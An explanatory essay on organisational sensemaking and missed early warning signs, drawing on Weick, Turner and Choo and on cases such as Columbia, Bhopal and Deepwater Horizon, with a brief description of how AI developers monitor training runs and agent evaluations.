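# Organisational sensemaking and missed early warning signs in high-hazard firms and AI developers

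## What is sensemaking, and what counts as an early warning sign?

Sensemaking is how people decide what is going on, and so what to do, from incomplete and ambiguous cues. Organisation researchers have studied it since the 1970s. Researchers who study industrial accidents took it up because inquiries kept finding that someone in or near the organisation had seen something odd some time before the disaster, and that the organisation had explained it away, filed it without acting or never heard of it. Much of the research concerns dangerous work such as spaceflight, chemical production, nuclear power and firefighting. Staff at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also have to judge from partial evidence whether a complicated system is behaving as it should.

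When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras filmed the strike but did not clearly show the damage. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) recounts that engineers and managers asked three times for better images of the shuttle in orbit. The Mission Management Team, the NASA group in charge of the flight, cancelled all three requests because they had not come through the proper channels, the team worried about delaying the schedule, and its members did not think foam could critically threaten the shuttle. On 1 February, superheated air entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. The managers in charge had known about the foam strike but misjudged its danger.

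### Sensemaking and four of its properties

*Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. It goes on all the time but is most visible when something violates an expectation, according to an earlier review cited in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway). An anomaly is an observation that does not fit what an organisation expects of its system.

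The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), listed seven properties of the process. Four of them bear directly on missed warnings.

Sensemaking starts from identity, because who people take themselves to be affects what an event means to them. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) repeat an anecdote from the psychologist Harry Helson about the American election of 1956, which produced a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The next day, a Republican colleague who was pleased about the president and a Democratic colleague who was pleased about Congress each told Helson that voters were getting more discriminating.

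Sensemaking also relies on extracted cues, the few details that people notice in a situation and use to interpret the rest. For Columbia, the main cue was a short piece of film.

Enactment is Weick's name for the way people's actions help create the situation they then have to interpret. Managers at Facit, which made mechanical calculators, wanted to know how serious a threat electronic calculators were, so they had salesmen interview Facit's customers. Nearly all the customers preferred mechanical machines, and this remained true even as the number of customers collapsed. The managers had produced the reassuring evidence themselves by choosing to ask Facit's own customers.

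The last of the four is that plausibility drives sensemaking more than accuracy does. People look for an account good enough to act on. In 2000 the drug company Merck had trial results in which patients on its arthritis drug Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on another drug, naproxen. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. This was plausible because a comparison of two active drugs cannot show by itself whether one does harm or the other does good. But according to Choo, Merck's chief scientist had told colleagues by e-mail that the cardiovascular risks "are clearly there". Merck dismissed later studies as flawed. In 2004 a trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the results. It found twice the risk in patients on Vioxx, and Merck withdrew the drug.

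### Noticing and interpreting

Starbuck and Milliken divide perception into two steps. The first is noticing, in which people sort what reaches them into signal and noise, and the second is placing the signal in a framework that gives it meaning. Starbuck and Milliken call only the second step "sensemaking", but Weick uses the word more broadly, so "interpreting" is the clearer name for that step. They concede that the two steps are hard to separate in practice, because what people notice affects their interpretation, which in turn affects what they notice next.

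Habit and the division of work both limit what people notice. They stop registering what is familiar, and whatever nobody is assigned to watch becomes background. Some of this is unavoidable and even useful, since a person who perceived everything without distortion would hear street noise as loudly as the voice on the telephone. *Barry Turner*, a journal retrospective on the British sociologist, reproduces his stronger claim that organisations achieve what little coordination they have by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of consideration. If he was right, an organisation with no blind spots could hardly function, and the practical problem is where the blind spots lie.

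The two failures call for different remedies. If nobody noticed the sign, the organisation can give someone the job of looking, measure something new, or encourage staff to report things outside their own assignment. Collecting more data may achieve little on its own. In the late 1950s a division of the Koppers Company, an American firm, bought a computer system that produced weekly and monthly reports on its plants. The figures contained large errors, which headquarters never discovered because hardly anyone there read the reports; the production schedulers telephoned the plants instead.

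When people have noticed a sign but misread it, more data of the same kind only gives them more to explain away. They need another framework, which may come from a colleague with a different background or from testing a rival explanation. Starbuck and Milliken see value in holding several frameworks at once, but they also note that people act more forcefully when they see things simply, and that competing accounts can unsettle an organisation's politics. The Columbia case shows how interpretation can in turn limit what people notice. Launch footage had shown the foam strike, and better images would have tested the managers' interpretation of it, but the managers saw no need for those images, partly because of that interpretation.

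### Turner's incubation period

Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the classic account of how warnings accumulate, drew on 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years. Turner saw surprise as part of what makes an event a disaster. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese slides on the book's second edition, gives his definition of a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or part of it with major unwanted consequences because precautions that people had accepted as adequate have collapsed.

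In the first of Turner's six stages, life is normal, and there are accepted beliefs about hazards, with laws and customs to match. In the second, the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood. In the third, a precipitating event gets everyone's attention and changes how they see what came before. The fourth stage, onset, is the immediate harm. The fifth is rescue and salvage, when people make hurried first adjustments to their understanding. In the sixth, which Turner called full cultural readjustment, inquiries report, and beliefs and precautions change to fit the new knowledge.

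Turner thought that the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant because so much has already built up by then, and that an inquiry explains little if it stops at the operator who made the error. He also argued that one person's mistake is rarely enough to cause a large disaster in an area that people thought secure. Such a disaster also takes time and the resources of a large organisation, whose hierarchy can amplify a small error near the top into a large and orderly one.

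Turner grouped the reasons why events go unnoticed during incubation. People may hold rigid beliefs, or a "decoy" problem may draw attention away from a larger one. Organisations disregard complaints from outsiders, and information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions fall out of date, so ignoring them seems normal, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

### Four ways in which a warning fails

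A second list of Turner's is easier to apply to particular cases, because it follows what happens to the information rather than people's state of mind. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes a summary by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, which gives five reasons why warnings fail. The first four can be used to classify where a warning failed. The fifth, that existing categories have no place for the information, explains why a warning fails more than where, because an observation without a category may go unrecorded, be misread or stay with the person who made it.

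1. *Unknown.* The people who needed the information did not have it. In June 2013 nineteen firefighters at Yarnell Hill in Arizona left burned, safe ground for a ranch that they also thought safe. A ridge hid the approaching fire from them and it overran them. Parrish and colleagues argue that the fire was changing the weather around it faster than the crew or its commanders could follow.
2. *Noted but not appreciated.* Someone had the information and gave it too little weight or the wrong meaning. The Vioxx trial belongs here, and so does the Columbia team's view of the foam.
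3. *Not put together.* Different people held pieces that meant little separately. In July 2001 an agent of the FBI, the American federal police, wrote from Phoenix that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office detained a flight student whom it suspected of a hijacking plot. Intelligence agencies also had reports of terrorist plans to use aircraft as weapons. Nobody assembled these into a warning that led to action before 11 September.
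4. *Not passed upward.* On the morning in January 1986 when the space shuttle Challenger exploded, a crew went out to inspect ice on the shuttle and the launch pad. Its members noticed very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters. Their assignment was ice, so, as Starbuck and Milliken relate, they did not report the temperatures.

Choo instead sorts failures into three kinds by cause. In an *epistemic blind spot*, the warning does not fit people's existing beliefs, or they have no frame of reference for recognising it. In *risk denial*, people register the warning, often in a formal report, but discount it because of their values, norms or priorities. In *structural impediment*, they recognise the warning, but rules, roles and divisions between departments severely hamper the response. The first two kinds are mostly subdivisions of "noted but not appreciated", but it is useful to distinguish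 failing to recognise a warning because of existing beliefs from discounting it because of other priorities.

The two schemes do not always agree about a case. Choo classifies the 2001 intelligence as a blind spot, because officials expected an attack overseas, and Columbia as a structural impediment, because the requests for images broke the rules about which channels to use. Both classifications are defensible but incomplete, since the Columbia managers also thought the foam was harmless. An accident usually involves several failed warnings, so it is safer to classify each piece of information separately than to give the whole accident one label.

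A failure falls outside these four classes if people recognise a warning, assess it correctly and then respond badly. Turner did not count this as part of incubation, and where it was the only cause he would have called the result an accident rather than a disaster. Such failures are hard to identify from outside. At the British bank Barings, internal auditors objected in mid-1994 that the trader Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office, which processes and records the trades, in Singapore. The chief executive of the bank's investment arm and other senior managers saw the audit report, but nobody had separated the roles by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995. Choo calls this risk denial and suggests possible motives: managers may think a risk is small, believe they can withstand it, or not want to expose their own mistakes. The first motive would put Barings in the second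 class above, and the last would put it outside the classification. Inaction looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the managers believed at the time.

### High-hazard technologies and AI development

A technology is high-hazard when its failure can cause catastrophic harm. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow included spaceflight, aviation, shipping, genetic engineering, dams, chemical works, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons among such technologies. He argued that occasional major accidents are inevitable, whatever the operators do, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that separate small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Choo gives a large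 university as an example of a system that is complex but loosely coupled, since staff can reschedule classes after a strike.

Turner and Nick Pidgeon, his co-author on the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, objected that complexity and coupling are hard to use in analysis and probably not independent. Perrow's claim was also narrower than is often assumed. He expected only a few disasters to be pure "system accidents" and attributed the vast majority to organisational and sociocultural factors, which could include failures of sensemaking.

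A training run is the long computation, often weeks on thousands of chips, that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until it does well on its training tasks. Engineers follow charts of its progress and look for sudden jumps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers run many of them before a release. In some evaluations the model works as an AI agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Developers usually run these tests in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, made up of computers with no open connection to the internet or the company's other systems, so that the effects of the agent's actions should stay inside. Automated monitoring is software, sometimes a second AI model, that reads the records of what models do and raises an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. On-call staff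 take turns answering the alerts, including at night and at weekends. Much of the noticing therefore happens in software, through rules written in advance, and on-call staff do the interpreting.

### What counts as an early warning sign

An early warning sign is an anomaly that was connected to a failure's causes and available before the failure. "Available" means that someone in or near the organisation had observed it or could have done so by ordinary means. The first of the four classes is therefore borderline, because if the information was unknown and out of reach, there was no sign to miss. Many arguments about blame after an accident are really about whether a case belongs in the first class or the second.

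People can check two parts of the definition at the time, whether an observation is anomalous and whether somebody has it, but they can establish its connection to a failure's causes with certainty only after the failure. In the 1950s people in Seattle began to find small pits in their car windscreens, and reports multiplied. Some residents blamed fallout from Soviet bomb tests and others blamed acid from new roads. Federal investigators ignored both theories and counted the pits. They found that the pits were no more common than before, and that people had simply started looking at their windscreens. Starbuck and Milliken point out that the faults in Challenger's boosters were a few among many design characteristics, some of which NASA had already classed as dangerous. Only tests after the explosion identified those faults as the errors that mattered. Knowing the outcome makes such signs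 look plainer than they were, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Before the event, people have only a collection of anomalies, many of them harmless, and limited time to investigate them.

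## How does commitment to an interpretation hide contrary evidence?

People who face many ambiguous anomalies and have little time usually settle on an explanation early because they have to act. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argued that acting on an explanation can commit people to it, and that they then overlook the evidence against it.

### Weick's argument

Weick's argument starts with operators facing a puzzling set of dials. They often cannot tell what is wrong until they try something and see what changes, but what they try may make matters worse. Doing nothing avoids that danger but leaves them confused. His example is the operating manual for methyl isocyanate, a toxic pesticide ingredient, at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. If operators could not stop a leak from a tank, the manual instructed them to dump the gas into a spare one. For anything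 else, it said, "The situation will determine the appropriate action." Weick replied that people's preconceptions usually determine what they do first, and that what they do first partly determines the situation.

Enactment in a crisis means that, after several rounds of action, people are responding largely to the results of their own earlier responses, which followed from their first guess. For example, when a gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature, the operator may tap the gauge, call a supervisor, walk out to the tank or go to tea. Each choice leads to different evidence. An operator who walks to the tank may hear it rumbling, but if they go to tea, the tank will be hotter when they return.

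People become committed to an action when it is public, freely chosen and hard to reverse, three conditions that Weick took from the organisational psychologist Gerald Salancik. Because they cannot easily undo or disown such an action, they have more at stake than in a private, reversible one. They therefore search harder for a justification and hold it more firmly than their other beliefs. The justification directs their attention to cues that fit it and makes them act confidently, which tends to produce more such cues. In time they take it for granted, so it is among the last things they examine when something goes wrong. In Weick's example, a person publicly declares that a working gauge is broken. In a crisis, the last possibility this person will consider is that the gauge works.

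Psychologists had already studied a related tendency, escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a failing course of action because they chose it. In an experiment by Barry Staw in the 1970s, business students decided how to divide a company's research money. After bad results, students who had made the original choice gave more to the failing division than students who had inherited the choice. Weick drew on Staw's work but was more interested in attention than in money, and he claimed that committed people fail to see bad results as bad.

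He also gave a role to two other factors, the first of which is capacity, meaning what people are able to do. Operators who can do nothing about a danger have a motive not to see it, while those with many possible responses are freer to notice bad news. Specialists tend to look for problems they know how to treat. Capacity also depends on how many people are in contact with the plant and on who has authority. In a crisis, authority often moves upward, sometimes to people who know less about the equipment. Workers at Bhopal recalled that the shift's plant superintendent, who came from the administrative side, arrived in near panic and asked what they should do.

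The other factor is expectations, especially those of senior managers, which can be self-fulfilling. Union Carbide's managers thought the Bhopal plant unimportant and spent little on it. Maintenance declined, skilled employees became discouraged and left, and the plant deteriorated further. The managers' original assumption was about business strategy and had no direct connection to safety.

### Bhopal, 1984

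The release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal on the night of 2 December 1984 killed thousands of people. By then the plant was losing money. Managers had cut the operating crew from twelve to six people per shift and disconnected the refrigeration, which saved electricity and freed the coolant for other uses. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), liquid methyl isocyanate should be kept between –10 and 0°C because it can otherwise react with itself and give off heat. The plant's sensors were crude, and it relied on workers to notice leaks when the vapour stung their eyes.

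Operators were supposed to keep storage tank 610 under nitrogen pressure so that nothing else could get in. *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, on a campaign website, quotes an official Indian committee's conclusion that this had been impossible since 22 October. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* reports that on 26 November workers tried and failed to pressurise the tank to move some of its contents. The cause appeared to be a defective valve. Managers switched to tank 611 and left the valve unrepaired. This solved the production problem but removed the immediate reason to find out what was wrong with tank 610, which held about 42 tons.

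At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 December, workers began washing out pipes connected to the venting system of tank 610. According to one well-documented theory, the water ran back into the tank and started a violent reaction. Weick accepted this theory and treated the failure to insert a slip blind (a plate that seals off the pipe being cleaned) as the triggering event.

According to *Bhopal disaster*, an archived Wikipedia article, the tank's pressure was normal at 10.30 p.m. and had risen fivefold, to 10 pounds per square inch, by 11 p.m. Two senior employees assumed the instrument was faulty. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator, adds that the reading was still within the tank's working range and that someone reported a leak at about the same time.

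Workers' eyes were stinging by 11.30. According to *The Crime of Union Carbide 08*, they reported a leak to the superintendent and the supervisor and were advised to spray water around it. By 11.45 they had found a leak, but staff put off dealing with it until after a tea break at 12.15 a.m., while the search for other leaks continued. At about 12.15 a protective disc on the tank burst and the safety valve opened. An operator who went out to the tank heard it rumbling and felt its heat. The siren sounded at about 12.30, but according to Weick's article, staff turned it off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes.

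More than an hour therefore passed between the first odd reading and the release, and in that hour the operators interpreted each cue as something minor, first a bad gauge and then a small leak that could wait. It is less certain how much they could have known. According to Bloch (2017), the gauge drew attention to the tank shortly after midnight, when the needle jumped past the top of its scale and it was too late to prevent the release. Both accounts may be true, since a modest rise at 11 p.m. could have preceded an extreme one an hour later. But a reading within the working range was a much weaker sign than it now appears to anyone who knows what was happening inside the tank.

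Weick's theory fits some of these events better than others. His best example is the siren. Management had publicly committed itself to keeping the dangerous process secret, partly to avoid needless alarm, and staff were slow to give an alarm when one was necessary. Weick made a similar argument about the refrigeration. After managers announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a September 1982 report, they took the plant's safety for granted, and switching off the cooling looked like a fairly safe way to save money.

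But managers had made these commitments long before the night of the leak. Weick offers no evidence that the two employees who distrusted the gauge had ever said publicly that it was broken. In a badly maintained plant, they might have suspected a faulty instrument without any prior commitment to that view. Weick acknowledges that sensemaking may play only a small part in a crisis and that his emphasis on it might border on hyperbole. He defends the emphasis because looking for how people contribute to a crisis may reveal places where they could intervene.

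In 1988, Weick described people who learn by acting and become attached to what they learn. In *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010), he revised his diagnosis, concluding that this close link between thinking and acting had broken down at Bhopal. Staff had a low standard of plausibility, so they accepted poor explanations. They felt little doubt and seldom updated their general picture of the plant or their immediate hunches. Much of their action was mindless, and the little they did to make sense of the crisis prolonged it.

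The later account fits the faulty-gauge explanation better. Someone could have tested that explanation by walking to the tank, and Weick noted in 1988 that anyone moving around the plant would have heard gurgling and seen drops of water near the tank. A belief that nobody bothers to test can hide contrary evidence as effectively as one that people defend. But someone defending a belief needs a way to give it up without losing face, while someone who has hardly thought about it needs a reason to go and look.

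### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon checked their well repeatedly and still reached the wrong conclusion. On 20 April 2010 they were preparing to leave Macondo, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico that the rig's owner, Transocean, was drilling for BP, the well's operator. Once the crew removed the heavy drilling mud that was holding back oil and gas, cement at the bottom of the well would have to keep them out.

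Only one test, the negative pressure test, could check the cement. In this test, the crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater so that the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure outside. They then release any remaining pressure, close the pipe and watch. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is sound and rises if something is leaking in. The crew could take readings from two pipes, the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line. The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill compares them to two straws in the same glass of water, since both led to the well and should have shown matching pressures. The report reconstructs the readings as follows.

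| Time (p.m.) | What the crew did | What they saw | What they should have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.53 | Sealed the well around the drill pipe | 2,325 psi on the drill pipe | About 700 psi less |
| 4.55 | Brought both pipes to 1,250 psi and opened the kill line to the well | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi; kill line fell to 645 psi | 1,250 psi on both |
| 4.58 | Released pressure from the drill pipe, then closed it | Fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 psi | A fall to zero and no rise |
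| 5.26 | Released pressure from the drill pipe again | Fell to zero as 15 barrels of water came out, then rose to 773 psi | Three to five barrels and no rise |
| 5.53 | Released pressure through the kill line | Drill pipe fell to zero, then rose to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes | No rise |
| After 6.40 | Released pressure from the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Zero on the kill line; still 1,400 psi on the drill pipe | Zero on both |

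The earliest anomalies could have had a harmless cause. At about 5.10 the crew saw fluid dropping in the riser, the wide pipe between the well and the rig, and traced the loss to a seal that was not tight enough. They tightened it and the level held. But the pressure then rose again, which the leaking seal could not fully explain.

When the pressure in the drill pipe reached 1,400 psi, the crew thought it needed explaining. Jason Anderson, Transocean's toolpusher (the supervisor of the drilling crew), called it a "bladder effect". He said heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the seal, which passed the pressure into the well below. According to the BP witnesses, he added that "this happens all the time", and the driller said he had seen it too. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure from the pipes would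 have removed it. The crew already had evidence against their explanation, because they had released the pressure three times and watched it come back.

They still had several reasons to be satisfied. Anderson was experienced and well regarded. Bob Kaluza, BP's well site leader for the day shift, later told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. Don Vidrine, who was taking over from Kaluza for the night, kept returning to the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. He insisted on the last test in the table, using the kill line as BP's permit specified, and half an hour without flow persuaded him that the well was secure. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), explains how he reconciled this with the 1,400 psi on the other pipe. He paid more attention to changes in pressure than to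 its level, so a steady reading that should have ended the discussion instead reassured him by suggesting that no gas was coming up.

The zero pressure reading on the kill line probably had a separate cause. The crew had used 454 barrels of an unusually dense fluid to keep the mud and seawater apart. It was made from leftover materials that BP would otherwise have had to ship ashore as hazardous waste. Some of the fluid had leaked below the seal and may have clogged the kill line, although a wrongly closed valve could also explain the reading.

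The *Chief Counsel's Report* concludes that the people on the rig assumed from the start that the cement was good, and kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves it was. The CSB counted 80 minutes of discussion and found no sign in the survivors' testimony that anyone had considered that the well might be leaking. Shortly before 9 p.m., a BP engineer in Houston who could see the recorded pressures on his screen called the rig. Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test but the crew had resolved them. The well blew out that night, and eleven people died. A week later, Kaluza still called the results "rock solid".

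Ignorance alone explains part of this. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the test, and neither company had a standard procedure for it. Nobody on the rig had calculated what pressures or volumes to expect, and Kaluza admitted that they had not discussed what to do if the test failed. People who do not know what a reading means may believe a confident colleague. Commitment better explains why people on the rig took every ambiguous result as evidence that the cement was sound, and why Kaluza still defended the test after the well had blown out. The evidence is incomplete. Anderson and the driller died, and both well site leaders declined to speak to the Chief Counsel's team. The story of the bladder effect comes from BP's interview notes and a BP trainee, and Transocean disputes it.

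### Watching people revise, or fail to revise, an explanation

*More and Less Effective Updating* (Christianson, 2019) examines updating, the revision of a provisional interpretation as new cues arrive. Christianson compared video recordings of 19 teams of emergency department staff treating a simulated patient in the same scenario, in which a piece of equipment was broken. The recordings allowed her to watch the teams at work, whereas inquiries have to reconstruct what people were thinking.

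The more effective teams kept watching for cues, interpreted them quickly, checked them with one another and tracked how they changed. They thought of a plausible explanation, tested it soon and watched what happened. The less effective teams missed or misread cues, or did not confirm them with colleagues. They were slow to form and test an explanation, often because caring for the patient sidetracked them.

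That last finding complicates the idea that people overlook evidence because they are defending a belief, since some teams were simply busy with important work. Christianson calls the skill of revising an understanding of the problem while continuing to treat the patient "trajectory management". Every team faced the same fault, so differences in the problem cannot explain the differences in performance. But she did not assign teams to different ways of working, so the better teams may have updated well because they were more capable in general.

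Barton and Sutcliffe (2009), in *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, studied the same difficulty in wildland firefighting by interviewing 28 people who did the work. They asked whether safety suffers because people cannot redirect action already under way. They reported that crews changed course when they re-evaluated what they were doing, and that noticing early warning signs was necessary for this but not enough. Crews re-evaluated when someone voiced a concern or actively sought another perspective. Institutional pressures and self-interest affected whether they then changed course.

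*Learning When to Stop Momentum*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers on this research, describes a crew that was deliberately burning 300 acres of overgrown land at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico in May 2000. A tiny patch of fire flared up again each time the crew thought they had put it out. It eventually escaped and burned about 47,000 acres, along with 300 homes and laboratory buildings. The article lists causes of such momentum, including the tendency to judge events against the plan without re-examining the plan, and to reinterpret contrary evidence to fit it, as Vidrine did with the steady 1,400 psi.

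Interviews are weaker evidence than video for what people noticed at the time, since firefighters who describe a past fire know how it ended. Both studies nevertheless found that a cue seldom changes anything until someone mentions it and a colleague responds. On Deepwater Horizon, Vidrine voiced his doubts, but others teased him and repeated the bladder effect explanation.

### Persistence and fixation

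Commitment also lets people act when they do not know what is going on. Weick argued in 1988 that a firm justification gives people enough structure to get their bearings, and that they can fill in a more accurate picture later. Acting on that justification also simplifies a confusing task, which matters because stress harms performance more on complex tasks than on simple ones. A crew that reopened its diagnosis at every new cue would never finish a response. Persistence is also often correct, because gauges do fail and most odd readings are not followed by a disaster.

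The outcome is a poor way to tell useful persistence from fixation, because people call the same behaviour determination when it succeeds. The difference has to be observable at the time. Christianson's more effective teams suggest one possible sign, which is whether people test their explanation by acting on it. These teams committed to an explanation long enough to do so, without waiting for certainty.

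Useful persistence requires an explanation that some observation could contradict. If the gauge was faulty, nothing else should have been wrong near the tank, so stinging eyes half an hour later counted against that explanation. If the bladder effect explained the pressure, the pressure should have disappeared when the crew released it. People who persist usefully can say what result would change their minds, and they treat that result as a problem when it occurs. In fixation, people keep the explanation and reinterpret the results to fit it.

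Whether to check again also depends on how much the check would disrupt the work and on what happens next. A team cannot abandon a patient to investigate equipment, and an operator cannot investigate every flicker of a needle. But at Macondo the crew could have taken the time to pump the misplaced fluid out of the well and restart the test, or to call the engineers onshore. They next removed the remaining mud from the riser, which reduced the weight holding back the oil and gas. The case for another check is strongest just before a step like that, because afterwards people have fewer ways to correct a mistake and, if Weick is right, more reason not to see it.

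One remedy is to have people commit to criteria for judging a test before they have an interpretation to defend. The *Chief Counsel's Report* recommends that written procedures for the pressure test state the expected pressures and volumes, the criteria for passing or failing, and what to do about anomalous readings. If a crew has agreed beforehand that any lasting rise in pressure is a failure, it can explain away such a rise only by breaking its own rule. This works only for tests and faults that someone has foreseen. For a leak that the manual does not cover, operators still have to form an explanation as they act, and somebody has to keep checking it while the others work.

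## How do routines and reporting lines filter out anomalies?

A routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of action that several people carry out, including the forms and categories they use to sort events. Agreeing in advance what counts as a failed test is one small part of a routine. Large organisations depend on routines because nobody has time to interpret every event afresh. A routine determines what people measure, which categories they can put an event into, who deals with each category, and how much proof they need to depart from normal procedure. It can therefore filter out an anomaly even when nobody has a personal stake in explaining it away, as happened with the ice crew before the Challenger launch.

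### The categories for foam

Foam insulation on the space shuttle's external tank kept the propellants cold and stopped ice from forming. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but most flights lost some foam. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near where the tank joined the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Investigators found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures of it, so they put the rate at about one flight in ten.

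NASA had several categories for a problem like this. The strictest was the In-Flight Anomaly, which required a named part of NASA to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. An "in-family" problem was one NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood, and an "out-of-family" problem was new or outside the expected range. "Accepted risk" meant a threat that NASA understood and could not eliminate but thought unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that NASA understood the threat and considered it harmless.

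Foam loss fitted none of these definitions well. NASA had seen it many times but was still unsure what caused it, and a problem that occurs on one flight in ten can't be called unlikely to recur. NASA had no category for a familiar but unexplained problem, so people used the closest label. After a bipod foam loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, while the office responsible for the tank said the same loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

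Which managers were responsible for a problem also affected what counted as solving it. NASA classified the first known loss of bipod foam, in 1983, as an In-Flight Anomaly. The managers responsible for the orbiter reported the anomaly closed once the damaged tiles had been repaired, and the paperwork for the next flight contained no mention of correcting the foam loss that had caused the damage.

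In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of bipod foam 12 inches long. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew about. The programme's control board instead assigned the tank office an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a remedy. The work did not have to be finished before the next launch, and its deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return. Because the loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's flight readiness review, and the review's documents do not mention it. The accident investigators thought that pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time had influenced the board's decision.

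### Three requests for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and the next day photo analysts saw the foam strike on film. Of the three camera sites that might have shown the impact, one had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and the third showed only the upper side of the wing.

Engineers first classified the strike as out-of-family. NASA's procedures then called for a Tiger Team, which *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* (Dunbar and Garud, 2009) describes as a group of experts with wide authority to ask questions and direct work. Managers never activated one. The engineers who would have belonged to it instead formed a Debris Assessment Team, which had the right experts but no clear standing with the managers running the flight.

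Two of the three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit got as far as the American military.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | On 22 January Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative and started an official request |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, prompted by his employees on the assessment team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin telephoned another Defense Department office, saying that he was only gathering information |
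| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, the assessment team's NASA co-chair | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | The next day Shack passed on word that the office responsible for the orbiter was not asking for outside help |

On the morning of 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about his call and Hale's. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she then asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the assessment team, the group analysing the strike, and has said she did not know its members wanted pictures. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8.30 a.m., within 90 minutes of NASA making it.

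The cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call, but members of the assessment team took it as a final answer to their own request. A day later Barbara Conte, of mission operations, offered to try another channel. Rocha declined, because he thought the programme's managers would have to support the request and had already made up their minds. Conte raised Rocha's concern with a flight director anyway. The director checked with a colleague and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". Spaceflight Now reported that the transcripts of the Mission Management Team's meetings contain no discussion of the requests.

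Ham's reasons were partly practical. Notes from the time record her saying that the programme could do nothing about any damage it found, and she worried that turning the shuttle to photograph the wing would interrupt its experiments. The accident investigators later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. They also found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the military's pictures would be or what they would cost, and nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know.

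### Why the engineers had to prove danger

A manager told Pam Madera, the assessment team's other co-chair, that the programme would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not name a rule that made it mandatory. Dunbar and Garud call this a catch-22, since the engineers needed pictures to establish how bad the damage was but could not get them without first showing that it might be bad.

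The team had to rely on calculation, mainly using a formula called Crater, which estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. Engineers had tested the formula on pieces of up to three cubic inches. The accident investigators estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer.

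The engineers used a similar formula for the panels on the wing's leading edge, which were made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Tests with ice in 1984 had shown when a strike would penetrate the panels. The formula predicted penetration at any angle above 15 degrees, and the one modelled path that reached the panels arrived at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not break through. Some were uneasy, but nobody analysed the panels further.

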